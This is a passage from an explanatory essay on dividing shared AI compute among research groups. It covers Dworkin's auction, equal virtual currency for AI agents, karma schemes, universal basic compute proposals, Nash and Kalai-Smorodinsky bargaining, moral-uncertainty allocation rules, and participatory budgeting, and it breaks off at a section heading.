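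Large blocks cause a different problem, because there may be no price at which only one group buys. If the operator sells a single 600-hour block and two groups have 100 credits each, both want it at any price up to 100 credits, and neither can afford it above that. The operator could break the tie by making the budgets unequal by a small random amount, which amounts to a lottery, or the groups could lend each other credits as in the three-week deal. If the operator instead sells a single kind of hour in any amount, every group spends its whole budget on it and they all get equal shares.

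A Pomona College class on Dworkin found that bidders could also gain by disguising what they were willing to pay. In the two-group example, the health group could pretend to value a daytime hour at 2 and an overnight hour at 3. The market would then clear at 0.8 credits for a daytime hour and 1.2 for an overnight hour. The health group would buy all 100 daytime hours for 80 credits and about 17 overnight hours with the other 20, raising its true utility from 300 to about 317. The language group's utility would fall from 200 to about 167, though the division would still be envy-free. But the health group needs a good guess at the language group's values to gain this way. If it claimed 1 and 3 instead, it would get only 75 overnight hours, and its true utility would fall to 75.

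### Needs that nobody chose

Dworkin wanted shares to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", according to a review of *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000). People's shares should reflect what they prefer, but nobody should have less because of a disadvantage they didn't choose. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, gives Dworkin's example of Louis, who has cultivated expensive tastes and so needs more than others to be equally satisfied. A rule that equalised satisfaction would give Louis a larger share and leave less for everyone else. The auction gives him the same number of tokens as everyone else, even if he ends up less satisfied.

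It is often hard to say whether a group chose its need for compute. If the health group insists on a model ten times larger than other clinics use, it resembles Louis. But the language group might need twice the usual hours because few recordings of its language exist, which none of its members chose. With the same 100 credits as the others, it could do only half as much.

Dworkin didn't think an auction could deal with disadvantages such as disability or lack of talent, since people can't transfer talents. He proposed a hypothetical insurance scheme instead. As Clayton explains it, the scheme is based on how much cover people would buy on average if they had equal resources and knew the facts, but didn't know their own chance of being disadvantaged. Disadvantaged people then receive what that cover would have paid out.

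For compute, suppose each of three groups had an equal chance of being the one with too few recordings, and the average group would have paid 10 credits to insure against it. The fund would hold 30 credits and pay them all to the language group. That group would then have 120 credits, and the others would have 90 each. If it still got half as much done per hour of compute, it could do as much with 120 credits as the others could with 60. That is more than before but well short of equality, because people who also want other things don't spend everything on insurance. The operator would also have to guess the premium, since nobody actually bought the policy.

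A group that tries a risky training method and fails gets nothing from this scheme. Dworkin called the outcome of a deliberate gamble "option luck" and held people responsible for it. He reserved compensation for "brute luck", the outcome of risks that people didn't choose to run.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that tastes can be brute luck too. In his example, Paul loves photography, which is expensive, while Fred enjoys fishing, which is cheaper. Cohen thought Paul deserved compensation if he had not chosen his taste. By that reasoning, the language group might deserve extra hours because its members never chose to care about this language. According to Clayton, Dworkin replied that what caused a disadvantage and who should bear it are separate questions, so showing that a taste is unchosen doesn't settle who should bear the disadvantage. Whoever is right about justice, Dworkin's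 position is easier for an operator to apply, because an operator can count the recordings but can't find out whether a group chose what it cares about.

### Equal currency for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly at Google DeepMind, applies Dworkin's auction to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. Every user would start with the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agent could spend on computing power, private datasets, specialised tools or priority for its tasks. The agent would bid more for what its user wants more, and might need approval for a large bid. The market's operator could issue new currency from time to time so that the division of resources keeps up with changing priorities.

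Agents could also pay each other to give way. In one of the paper's scenarios, two agents try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One accepts a less suitable place, and the other pays it in virtual currency, which the first agent can spend on requests its user cares about more. The same arrangement would work for two research groups that both want tonight's priority slot.

The paper's version of the envy test counts unspent currency as part of each user's bundle. That makes sense here because users could spend their leftover currency next month, unlike in a one-off auction.

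Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge problems with their proposal. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more done with the same resources. They cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If so, equal currency doesn't give users equal purchasing power. The health group's false bid shows how much skill can matter. A good agent would have gained 17 points by claiming 2 and 3, while a clumsy one might have lost 225 by claiming 1 and 3.

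One reply is that users could submit their values to a single program that computes prices and bids for everyone in the same way, instead of having their agents bid. This would stop clever timing and haggling, but users could still misreport their values. Misreporting matters less in a large market, since one user among thousands has little effect on prices. Some agents would still use their hours of compute better than others, but an operator might not mind, because more work would get done.

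The auction also serves only people who take part. Tomašev and colleagues say that people without agents, or who don't want an agent to bid for them, would need another mechanism. A trustee could bid for them but would have to decide what they want, which the auction was meant to make unnecessary. An operator could instead reserve some compute for them, but someone would have to decide how much.

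Budgets could also become unequal if people can exchange the virtual currency for ordinary money. The paper considers allowing this, but warns that regulators would have to keep such exchange from defeating the currency's purpose. Without limits, users with more money could buy more of the currency. The envy test still doesn't account for objections to how others use what they buy.

### Credits inside an organisation

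Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs until a merger in 2023, had an internal market for chips. Each researcher received credits, and the price of chips rose and fell with demand, according to Andrew Dai and another former Google researcher, Anna Goldie, in the Los Angeles Times story. Some researchers pooled their credits or used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Goldie calls this "a powerful way that you could bond together".

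Pooling credits is a good way to get large blocks of compute. Someone whose experiment needs five people's credits has to persuade four colleagues, who may have different reasons for helping, but doesn't need a manager's approval. Pooling probably works less well for a flagship model that needs most of a company's chips for months. Google formed its present lab to catch up with competitors, by merging Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure. Credits can also only divide the compute that the owner makes available. Google still has a pool for individual researchers, but Dai says it shrinks when the company trains large models.

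In a "karma" scheme, parties pay each other in points that are worth nothing outside the scheme, and a party that gives way now can claim more later. Suppose the language group keeps its usual 300 hours, and the health and audit groups start with 10 points each and bid every week for the remaining 600 hours. The higher bidder gets the hours and pays its bid to the other group. In the first week the health group has a deadline and bids 6, while the audit group bids 2. The health group wins, which leaves it with 4 points and the audit group with 16. The next week the audit group can win with a bid of 5, because the health group has only 4 points.

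Fair-share scheduling also favours groups that have used less recently, but karma lets a group choose when its turn matters most. Nobody has to compare utilities across groups, because each group only weighs its hours this week against its hours in later weeks. It would be hard for a group to gain by exaggerating a deadline, since doing so uses up points it will want later.

Karma works best for parties that will be around for a long time and whose needs go up and down. The language group's oldest speakers can't wait for its turn. A group that needs twice as much as the others every week never builds up points. In the last weeks before a cluster closes, everyone bids whatever they have left, since the points are about to become worthless. As with schedulers, a group can gain by registering twice, since it starts with twice the points.

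### A slice of compute for everyone

Giving every person an equal share makes it harder for a party to gain by splitting in two. In 2024 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested what he called universal basic compute. "Everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute," he said on a podcast, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to something like cancer research. Altman had earlier backed cash payments, and TechSpot reports that a trial he began gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. He thought a slice of a very capable model might become more valuable than money.

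If people can freely resell their slice of compute, it is worth about as much to them as its market price in cash. But the choice between a slice and cash affects who bears the risk of price changes. When rents rise, someone with a fixed cash payment can buy less compute, while someone with a slice can still run the same jobs. When rents fall, as they did in November 2026, a seller gets less for the same slice. World supply is growing so fast that a slice defined as a fixed number of hours, rather than a percentage of the total, would soon be a very small part of that supply.

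Donated slices could help groups that a panel would overlook. If each of the language's 40,000 speakers had one hour a month and donated a quarter of it, the language group would have 10,000 hours a month, more than twice what the whole 900-hour cluster provides. The audit group would have more trouble finding donors, because many of the people it protects have never heard of it. Equal shares for people favour the causes with the most supporters, which may not be the ones that would help the most people.

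Altman's 2026 statements are less definite. At an infrastructure summit in March, he described a future where people buy AI "on a meter", like electricity or water. If there isn't enough, he said, either it "goes to rich people" or society makes central planning decisions about its use, which in his view nearly always go badly. His answer was "to just flood the market", according to Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter*. A large supply would lower prices, but metered sale is Dworkin's auction without the equal tokens, so people with more money could still buy more. Altman also left out the option of giving everyone an equal budget for scarce AI, so that neither wealth nor a planner decides which projects run.

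Later in 2026 he said he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had. He now wanted "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" (Weeks, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*).

OpenAI has proposed a "Right to AI", a phrase it was already using in 2025. In an opinion piece, Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, its policy head compared AI to electricity and clean water and called for a baseline that everyone can afford. He added that this did not mean "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with a twelve-page paper, which it announced in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) and described as "early and exploratory". According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*,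 the right would let schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities use foundational models affordably. OpenAI says more than 400 people and organisations had sent responses by 9 June.

This is a guaranteed minimum of model access, which is a much weaker promise than an equal share of compute. It would let a village clinic ask a model questions, but it wouldn't give the health group the GPU-hours to train its own. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns G20 ministers that AI could "deepen and compound incumbents' advantages" if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents. A right to a baseline model wouldn't give smaller institutions access to those agents.

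### Use, resale, income and votes

Plans for sharing AI with everyone tend to combine rights that a government or company could grant separately. A right to use lets a person run jobs or queries. A right to resell lets her sell that access instead. A right to income gives her part of the money AI earns, whether or not she uses it. A right to vote gives her a say in what the owner does. Altman's 2024 proposal would give people a slice of compute to use or resell, while the "Right to AI" is about use.

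OpenAI's April paper deals with income in a separate proposal, a Public Wealth Fund. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would give every citizen a stake in the AI economy, including people who have no investments. The Decoder reports that it would pass the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens. If such a fund owned 5% of an AI company, each citizen would get a small payment, only in profitable years, and no time on the company's chips. Someone who wanted to protect a dying language could spend the payment on compute if it was large enough and anyone had compute to sell.

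Shareholders don't always get to vote either. Ordinary shares usually carry votes, but companies can issue shares without them, and when a fund owns the shares, its managers normally cast the votes. Citizens would have a say only if the fund's rules passed the votes on to them or let them choose the managers. Altman's "collective ownership" could mean any of these.

A vote would matter most to people whose complaint is about the company's conduct. With only a right to use, the audit group can test a model and find a dangerous fault, but it can't make the company repair it. Income might even make the public want the repair less, if it would cost the fund money. But one vote among millions carries very little influence, and a majority of citizens may care more about the payment than about the fault.

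### Resale and dependence on the issuer

Although the right to resell is the easiest of these to defend for one person, it is the hardest to defend for a whole population. Suppose 1,000 people each have 10 GPU-hours a month, and 700 of them sell to the same company at $2 an hour. Each seller gets $20 for hours she would have wasted, but the company now controls 7,000 of the 10,000 hours and may use them in ways the sellers dislike. No seller could have prevented this by keeping her own ten hours, so selling may be sensible for each of them even if they would all prefer that nobody sold.

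A ban on resale would stop this, but people who can't use their hours would get nothing from them, and the health and audit groups could no longer make their three-week deal. The issuer could instead let people sell only one month at a time, so that everyone gets the right back the next month, or cap how much any buyer may hold. It could also let people swap hours for other hours but not sell them for cash. The case for a ban would be stronger if votes came with the hours, but the simplest remedy would be to attach votes to people instead, so that a company buying hours would gain no votes. The results of resale should also be compared with the present, when a few companies already own most of the world's AI compute and most people receive nothing in return.

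Dependence on the issuer is a more serious problem for company-run plans. Weeks objects that compute credits could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations, and argues that real redistribution needs public legislation and progressive taxation. A slice of GPT-7 could be spent only at OpenAI. If the company charged twice as many credits for a query, everyone's slice would buy half as much. If it banned a use, holders couldn't take their slices to a competitor that allowed it, as they could with cash.

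A law could make the credits valid with any provider, or a public body could issue them and run some of the chips itself. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have done part of this. Along with setting safety rules for large AI models, it would have created CalCompute, a public cloud for start-ups, researchers and community groups. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* recounts that OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, and he did. On a sympathetic reading, which the article allows, the company objected mainly to a state regulating such matters. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that some harsher critics call OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

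OpenAI's motives are relevant to who should issue the credits, though they don't settle whether a right to AI is a good idea. If a government issued them, people would depend on it instead, and it too could cut a budget or forbid a use it dislikes. But citizens can at least vote a government out. If the credits work with several providers, neither the government nor any one company alone decides what a GPU-hour is worth.

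## Bargaining between value systems over a divisible resource

An auction works best when no single buyer can move prices much. Two or three parties who share a machine can instead negotiate a division directly. People use bargaining theory, a part of game theory, to work out which agreement the parties would reach, or which one a fair arbitrator should propose.

Suppose a donor offers the health group and the language group 1,000 GPU-hours if they can agree on how to divide them. Otherwise, the donor will give the hours to someone else. Each group values every hour equally, so the number of hours it receives can serve as its utility.

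### Nash's solution

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gives the standard treatment, which describes a negotiation by a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities (*u*₁, *u*₂) that the parties could reach by agreeing, which here means all pairs of non-negative numbers that add up to 1,000 or less. The disagreement point (*d*₁, *d*₂) is what each party gets if the talks fail, which is (0, 0) here because neither group has anything to fall back on. The parties may also agree on a lottery between two divisions.

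Nash then listed conditions that a good rule should meet. The philosophers Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) use his rule in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* and state the conditions as follows.

- Scale invariance: rescaling one party's utilities doesn't change the agreement.
- Pareto efficiency: the agreement is efficient among the feasible ones.
- Symmetry: parties with the same utilities and the same fallback do equally well.
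- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an agreement that the rule would not have chosen makes no difference.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than the disagreement point, it picks the one that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

This is the Nash product again, applied to the parties' gains over their fallbacks. In the example, the equal split of 500 hours each gives the largest product, 250,000, while a 600 to 400 split gives 240,000.

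To prove this, we first rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible agreement can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product above 1, the maximum. Now consider a larger problem where every pair adding up to 2 or less is feasible. Symmetry and efficiency together require (1, 1) there. We can get from this problem to the real one by removing only agreements that the rule didn't choose, so by independence the real problem's solution is also (1, 1). Scale invariance then lets us return to the original units.

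As in the auction, changing the units of one group's utility doesn't change which division has the largest product, so the rule doesn't require comparing utilities between groups. Adding 50 points to all of a group's utilities makes no difference either, because the 50 cancels out when we subtract the group's fallback utility.

But the rule does respond to how each group feels about gambles. Suppose the language group would be equally happy with 250 hours for certain or a coin toss between all 1,000 hours and none. Its utility could then be √(*x*/1000) for *x* hours. Maximizing the product of the utilities now gives it 333 hours and the health group 667. The language group's aversion to risk reduces its share by 167 hours. It therefore has a reason to pretend to be less risk-averse than it is, so Nash's rule is not strategy-proof.

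### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions also singles out one rule for two parties. They replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Under their rule, each party gains the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other got only its fallback.

If the health group and the language group are dividing 1,000 hours and neither has a fallback, each could gain up to 1,000, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each group half, as does Nash's rule. The two rules disagree if the language group can't use more than 500 hours. Nash's rule still gives each group 500, because the limit only excludes divisions the rule would not have chosen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the health group 667 hours and the language group 333, about two thirds of the most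 each could have gained.

The argument for monotonicity is that a party shouldn't lose when its options improve. Suppose the health group and the language group score each possible schedule out of 100, and can alternate between schedules. Each group's favourite scores 100 for itself and 0 for the other, and a compromise scores 75 for both. Nash's rule selects the compromise. An engineer then finds a schedule that scores 100 for the health group and 70 for the language group. For any given health group score, the language group can now do at least as well as before. But Nash's rule selects the new schedule, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, and the language group falls from 75 to 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would alternate between the new schedule and the language group's favourite, so that each group averages about 77.

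Either rule can therefore look unfair to the language group. Nash's rule seems the better choice for dividing GPU-hours. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, a group with modest needs gets less because it can't use the whole machine, so it could easily get more by falsely claiming that it can. Under Nash's rule, the group in this example gains nothing by claiming a use for hours beyond 500.

### Whether outside options should count

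Now suppose the groups have something to fall back on. If the talks fail, a hospital will lend the health group 400 hours and a university will lend the language group 100. Both lenders will withdraw if the groups accept the donor's hours. The product to maximise is now

(*x*₁ − 400) × (*x*₂ − 100).

Without the donor, the health group could get 400 hours and the language group 100, so an agreement adds 500 hours. Nash's rule divides this surplus equally, 250 hours each, so the health group gets 650 hours and the language group gets 350.

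The parties can also have unequal bargaining weights, which appear as exponents. With weights of 60 and 40, the rule maximises

(*x*₁ − 400)^0.6 × (*x*₂ − 100)^0.4,

which divides the surplus 300 to 200 and the hours 700 to 300. The formula doesn't explain where the weights come from. The donor might base them on membership or past contributions, while in some models of haggling the party that can better afford to wait has the larger weight.

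The health group won't accept less than the 400 hours it can get elsewhere, but that only justifies a minimum of 400. An equal split would give the group 500 hours, so it would still have no reason to walk away, and giving it 650 needs a further argument. One possible argument is that the health group gives up 400 hours to join the deal while the language group gives up only 100, much as one business partner may put in more money than another. This is a fairly good argument if the health group earned its fallback through its own work. But if the group has that fallback only because there is a rich hospital nearby, the rule gives more hours to the group that needed the donor less.

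The answer also changes if the lenders don't withdraw, because the groups then keep their outside hours whether or not they reach a deal and can gain only the donor's hours. Nash's rule gives each group 500 of these, for totals of 900 and 600. A donor who wanted equal totals would instead give the health group 350 and the language group 650, bringing each to 750. The same loan can therefore raise the health group's share of the donor's hours, lower it or leave it unchanged.

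If a group's outside options affect its share, groups have a reason to acquire them, perhaps by paying to reserve chips they never intend to use. They may also try to worsen each other's outside options, which brings threats into the bargaining.

The disagreement point can also determine whether a plan is acceptable at all. In the earlier two-week plan for the 900-hour cluster, the health and audit groups take turns with 600 hours. If failing to agree would leave every group with nothing, the Nash product of the three groups' average weekly scores is higher for taking turns (126,000) than for equal shares (64,000). If each group already has a right to 300 hours, taking turns leaves the audit group below its fallback, so the Nash bargaining rule excludes the plan.

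### Dividing one person's money among moral theories

Philosophers have worked on a closely related problem, in which one person must decide how to spend a budget when she isn't sure which moral theory is true. She has some credence, or degree of belief, in each of several theories, and the theories disagree about how to spend the money. The rules philosophers have proposed for this problem become rules for sharing a cluster if we replace the theories with groups and the money with GPU-hours.

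Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, tests these rules on a case he calls Distribution. An investment banker plans to give away most of her lifetime earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of the money, and 40% in a theory on which the best use by far is charities that fight climate change for the benefit of future generations. The theories are otherwise the same. Lloyd thinks she may reasonably give 60% to health and 40% to climate.

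Several well-known rules don't support this answer. If she follows whichever theory she finds more likely, health gets everything. Health also gets everything if she weights each theory's scores by her credence and adds them up, assuming each theory rates a dollar for its own cause as five times better than a dollar for the other. Yet large donors seem to divide their money in roughly Lloyd's way. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and splits its funds among several "worldviews".

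*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. The banker imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, here 60 and 40. The delegates can trade votes, propose new options and make deals. They believe that an option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact, the banker does whatever gets the most votes. Because the delegates are imaginary, Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they don't know this.

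Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as bargainers and use the Nash product, with the decision-maker's credences in the theories as bargaining weights. The theories own nothing at the start, and can agree on any action open to the decision-maker or any lottery between actions. The disagreement point is hard to define because there is no fact about what would happen if two theories failed to agree. They suggest several candidates. One is a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding everything equals its credence. Another gives each theory the available outcome it ranks worst, and a third is whatever would happen if the decision-maker did nothing.

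Lloyd instead gives the theories property. Each one starts with a share of the money in proportion to its credence, and can spend it, trade it or sign contracts about how to use it, including contracts about future decisions. If a trade could happen at several prices, Lloyd considers every efficient deal that leaves nobody worse off than not trading. For each of these deals, he works out what fraction of them each party ranks no higher than that deal, and he picks the deal whose lowest fraction is highest. In the example with fallbacks of 400 and 100 hours, the acceptable deals give the health group between 400 and 900 hours, and this method picks the middle one, 650. Nash's rule gives the same answer there, but Lloyd's method uses only the parties' rankings of the deals. Lloyd regards this as an advantage because some moral theories treat risk in ways that ordinary utilities can't represent.

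Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, proposed giving each moral theory resources in proportion to one's credence in it and letting the theories bargain. Kaczmarek and colleagues' later version, which they call the moral marketplace, makes these proportional shares the disagreement point and uses the Nash product to divide any gains from trade.

The table shows how much of the banker's money each approach gives to health. In the middle column, each theory values every dollar equally. In the last column, the health theory is risk-averse and values *h*% of the money at √(*h*/100). The parliament paper predates the Distribution case, so the parliament's entries are what its rules seem to imply.

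| Approach | Both theories neutral about risk | Health theory risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Newberry and Ord | 100%, unless the delegates make a deal | Between 36% and 60% |
| Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, lottery as fallback | 60% | About 50% |
| Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, worst outcomes as fallback | 60% | About 43% |
| Lloyd | 60% | 60% |
| Kaczmarek and colleagues | 60% | 60% |

The health theory is risk-averse and would accept 36% for certain instead of a 60% chance of everything, because √0.36 = 0.6. The climate theory prefers any split that gives health less than 60% to the same lottery. Both theories therefore gain from a split that gives health between 36% and 60%, but the parliament's voting rules don't determine which one. Maximizing the Nash product does, and it gives the health theory a smaller share because of its risk aversion, as it did with the language group earlier. (Lloyd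 gives half for both fallbacks, but the formula gives 43% when the fallback is the worst outcomes.) Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's risk aversion should reduce its share. Under the two property-based approaches it doesn't, because each theory already owns its share and doesn't risk losing it.

Proportional ownership doesn't always lead to proportional spending. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor, Jane, who is equally torn between a theory that wants more people born and one that wants fewer. If the theories spend their halves separately, one pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both theories think malaria nets are fairly good. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the theories' scores are

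10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*.

Spending separately gives each theory 0, while spending everything on nets gives each 3 and maximises the product. Two research groups with opposed projects could strike the same kind of bargain. Philosophers call such bargains between real people moral trade.

### Insensitivity to stakes

In all of these approaches, a theory's starting share doesn't increase with how much it holds to be at stake. In Lloyd's example, replacing one theory with a version that multiplies all its differences in value by 100 doesn't change the division. Similarly, the language group's claim to hours wouldn't grow if its project were the last chance to record its oldest speakers.

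Lloyd replies that there is no common scale on which one theory's stakes could be larger than another's. He compares the view that we should maximise total happiness with the view that we should maximise average happiness. If one unit of either counts equally, then raising the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness matters 12 billion times more on the total view than on the average view, which is hard to believe. Making a unit of average happiness worth much more produces absurd results in other cases. This is a strong argument about abstract theories, but it is less convincing about people. Most of us think we can tell that someone going blind has more at stake than someone whose software runs slowly, even if we can't put a number on it.

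Ignoring declared stakes also has an advantage, because a research group cannot increase its share by claiming that its project is infinitely important. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a person who has almost no faith in a religion but accepts that, if it is true, saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. If she weights the stakes by her credence, all her giving may go to saving souls. Under the Nash product, the larger stakes would make no difference. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are more cautious. They show that a theory with very low credence can still win if the disagreement point is bad enough for its rival, and they leave open whether such outcomes are wrong.

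Each theory can also have more influence over the decisions that matter most by its own standards. In one of Lloyd's examples, two equally likely theories have 100 units to spend now and another 100 later. One theory places most value on something the agent can buy only now, and the other on something available only later. If each theory controls half the spending both times, each scores 750. If one controls all the spending now and the other controls all of it later, each scores 1,100. The language group could do something similar by giving up hours next year for more hours this year, while its oldest speakers are still alive. Such trades protect a party whose needs vary over time, but they don't help one for which every decision is urgent.

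### How decisions are grouped

The parties can make such a trade only if they discuss both decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She finds two moral theories equally plausible. According to the first, reducing extinction risk matters a great deal, and killing one person is slightly better than letting two die. According to the second, killing is terrible, and helping the homeless is a slightly better use of the money.

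If the theories bargain over each choice separately, the Nash product recommends a coin toss for each. If they bargain over both at once, each gets its way on the choice that matters to it, so Jenny doesn't kill anyone and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assign scores under which this outcome is worth 9 to each theory, whereas the two coin tosses are worth 0 on average. They object that any way of grouping choices seems arbitrary, unless the theories bargain over every choice in Jenny's life at once.

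Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should group together all the decisions she can make now. Jenny can easily settle both questions today, but she can't plan the rest of her life. Newberry and Ord rely on common sense about which decisions warrant a session of parliament, and admit a dilemma. Taking decisions one at a time can lead to a series of choices that is worse than some other series according to every theory, while combining them all makes the problem too complicated to solve.

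Real groups have an advantage over theories here because they can ask to negotiate two issues together. If the donor holds separate meetings on GPU-hours and storage, the health and language groups can still discuss a deal covering both outside the meetings. But an operator who forbids such deals, or schedules the issues a year apart, can change the result without changing anyone's share.

As with schedulers, a group can gain by registering twice. Under Nash's rule without weights, it would get 667 of the 1,000 hours instead of 500. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this because a theory that splits in two splits its credence, so its combined weight stays the same. In the moral marketplace, splitting doesn't increase a theory's starting share either, but it could increase the theory's part of the gains from trade if each new party adds another factor to the product.

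The number of options can also mislead us about how to divide a resource. Lloyd cites evidence that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put that share into stocks. The appeal of a 60 to 40 split may come from the same habit of giving something to every option. Lloyd answers that his intuition about moral theories survives reflection much better than his intuition about investments. Readers who don't share that intuition have less reason to accept proportional shares for theories, but groups may still want proportional shares because each would otherwise risk getting nothing.

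### Choices that can't be divided

Proportional shares don't work when a choice is all or nothing. For these cases, Lloyd proposes giving each theory a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the theory's credence, and allowing contracts between theories before the draw. Suppose the cluster can train only one large model this month. The health group's design scores 100 for the health group and 0 for the audit group, the audit group's design does the reverse, and a joint design scores 60 for each. With equal chances of winning, each group expects 50 from the draw, so both prefer to skip it and sign a contract for the joint design.

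If no such compromise exists, somebody has to hold the lottery, and people disagree about whether that is acceptable. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a person who can stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man in front of it. She has 10% credence in a theory that requires her to push him and 90% in one that forbids it, so the lottery gives a 10% chance that she pushes him. One of the three co-authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The paper also offers an alternative in which the theories bargain as if the lottery will take place, but the person then takes the option most likely to win it.

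This alternative would be much harder to defend between groups. If the health group always holds 60% of the tickets and the audit group 40%, the audit group loses every time they fail to agree. It would notice this after a few months, and the health group would then have no reason to bargain. Newberry and Ord's parliament has the same problem, since real delegates would soon learn that the option with the most votes always wins. Groups have to actually hold the lottery to keep the incentive to compromise.

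Several small lotteries are less likely than one large one to leave a group with nothing. Lloyd would hold a separate draw for each indivisible unit. If the operator offers ten blocks of 100 hours, a group with a 40% chance of winning each draw has about a 0.6% chance of getting no hours, compared with 60% in a single draw for all 1,000 hours. As the blocks get smaller, the result approaches a proportional division.

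Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that when both theories are risk-neutral, a 60 to 40 split is no better under the Nash product than a single lottery for the whole budget with the same odds. They doubt that donors who like splitting their money would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for all of it. This and the grouping problem led them in 2019 to tentatively prefer a version of the weighted sum. In the published version (2024), they call it an open question which approach is better.

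### When the theories are people

Moral theories can be given shares according to credences, but groups have no close equivalent. The banker gives the health theory 60% because she thinks it is probably right. A donor who divided hours by how likely each group was to be right would be judging the groups' values, which they wanted to avoid. The donor needs another basis, and the usual ones lead to different divisions. If the health group has 30 members and the language group 20, dividing by headcount gives them 600 and 400 hours. If the health group paid 80% of the cluster's past running costs, dividing by contribution gives them 800 and 200. If the language group needs 550 hours to finish its recordings in time and the health group can manage with 450, dividing by need gives the language group more. Once the donor has chosen a basis, the groups can trade from there exactly as theories would,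 but their trades aren't evidence that the starting shares were fair.

Consent also matters when the parties are groups, because a group can object that it has been wronged, and it can leave. If the banker ignores one of her theories, she may be making a mistake, but she doesn't wrong the theory. The need for consent counts in favour of the approaches that start from property. When each group owns a share, nobody can move its hours without its agreement, and every deal has to be good for everyone who signs it. A rule that only maximises a product with nothing as the fallback doesn't protect groups in this way, as the audit group found when the operator proposed taking turns. But a contract protects only the parties to it, so the health and audit groups could still agree on a project that harms the language group.

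A promise between people is also more binding than one between theories held by a single person. Lloyd thinks that if the banker loses faith in a theory, the theory's rights under earlier contracts should shrink, because her past beliefs shouldn't govern what she does now. That is reasonable when both sides of the contract are her own beliefs. If the health group lends the language group 200 hours this month and then loses half its members, its share of future hours might fairly fall, but the language group still owes it 200 hours.

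## Choosing joint projects for a shared compute budget

When groups bargain over GPU-hours, any hour one group gets is unavailable to the others. But if a cluster trains an open model, builds a dataset or tests a popular AI system for dangerous faults, everybody who wants the result can use it, no matter who supplied the hours.

Suppose a research network has 100 members and 1,000 GPU-hours, and every proposed project takes 200 hours. An equal share is 10 hours per member, which isn't enough to run any project. Twenty members could pool their shares to run one, but each would rather leave it to twenty others, since she could use the result anyway. Economists expect people who decide separately to contribute too little to shared goods like these, so the members do better to choose projects together. A simple way is approval voting, in which each member marks every project she wants to run.

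### Funding the projects with the most votes

Sixty members approve five health projects, and the other 40 approve five language projects. If the operator funds projects in order of votes, the health projects come first with 60 votes each and use all 1,000 hours. The members who approved the language projects get nothing, although they make up two fifths of the network.

Cities have the same problem with participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. The vast majority of these cities fund the projects with the most votes, according to *Participatory Budgeting* (2023). Under this rule, a group can win all the money without being a majority. In *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron imagine a city of 400,000 people in four districts, where residents vote only for projects in their own district. The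 largest district, with 120,000 residents, gets the whole budget.

Many cities avoid this by dividing the money among districts before the vote. But then parents or cyclists who live in different districts can't combine their votes. Fixed quotas for health and language projects would have a similar effect at the cluster. A speech tool for clinics might appeal both to members who favor health projects and to those who favor language projects, and someone would have to decide which quota its compute would come from.

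### The Method of Equal Shares

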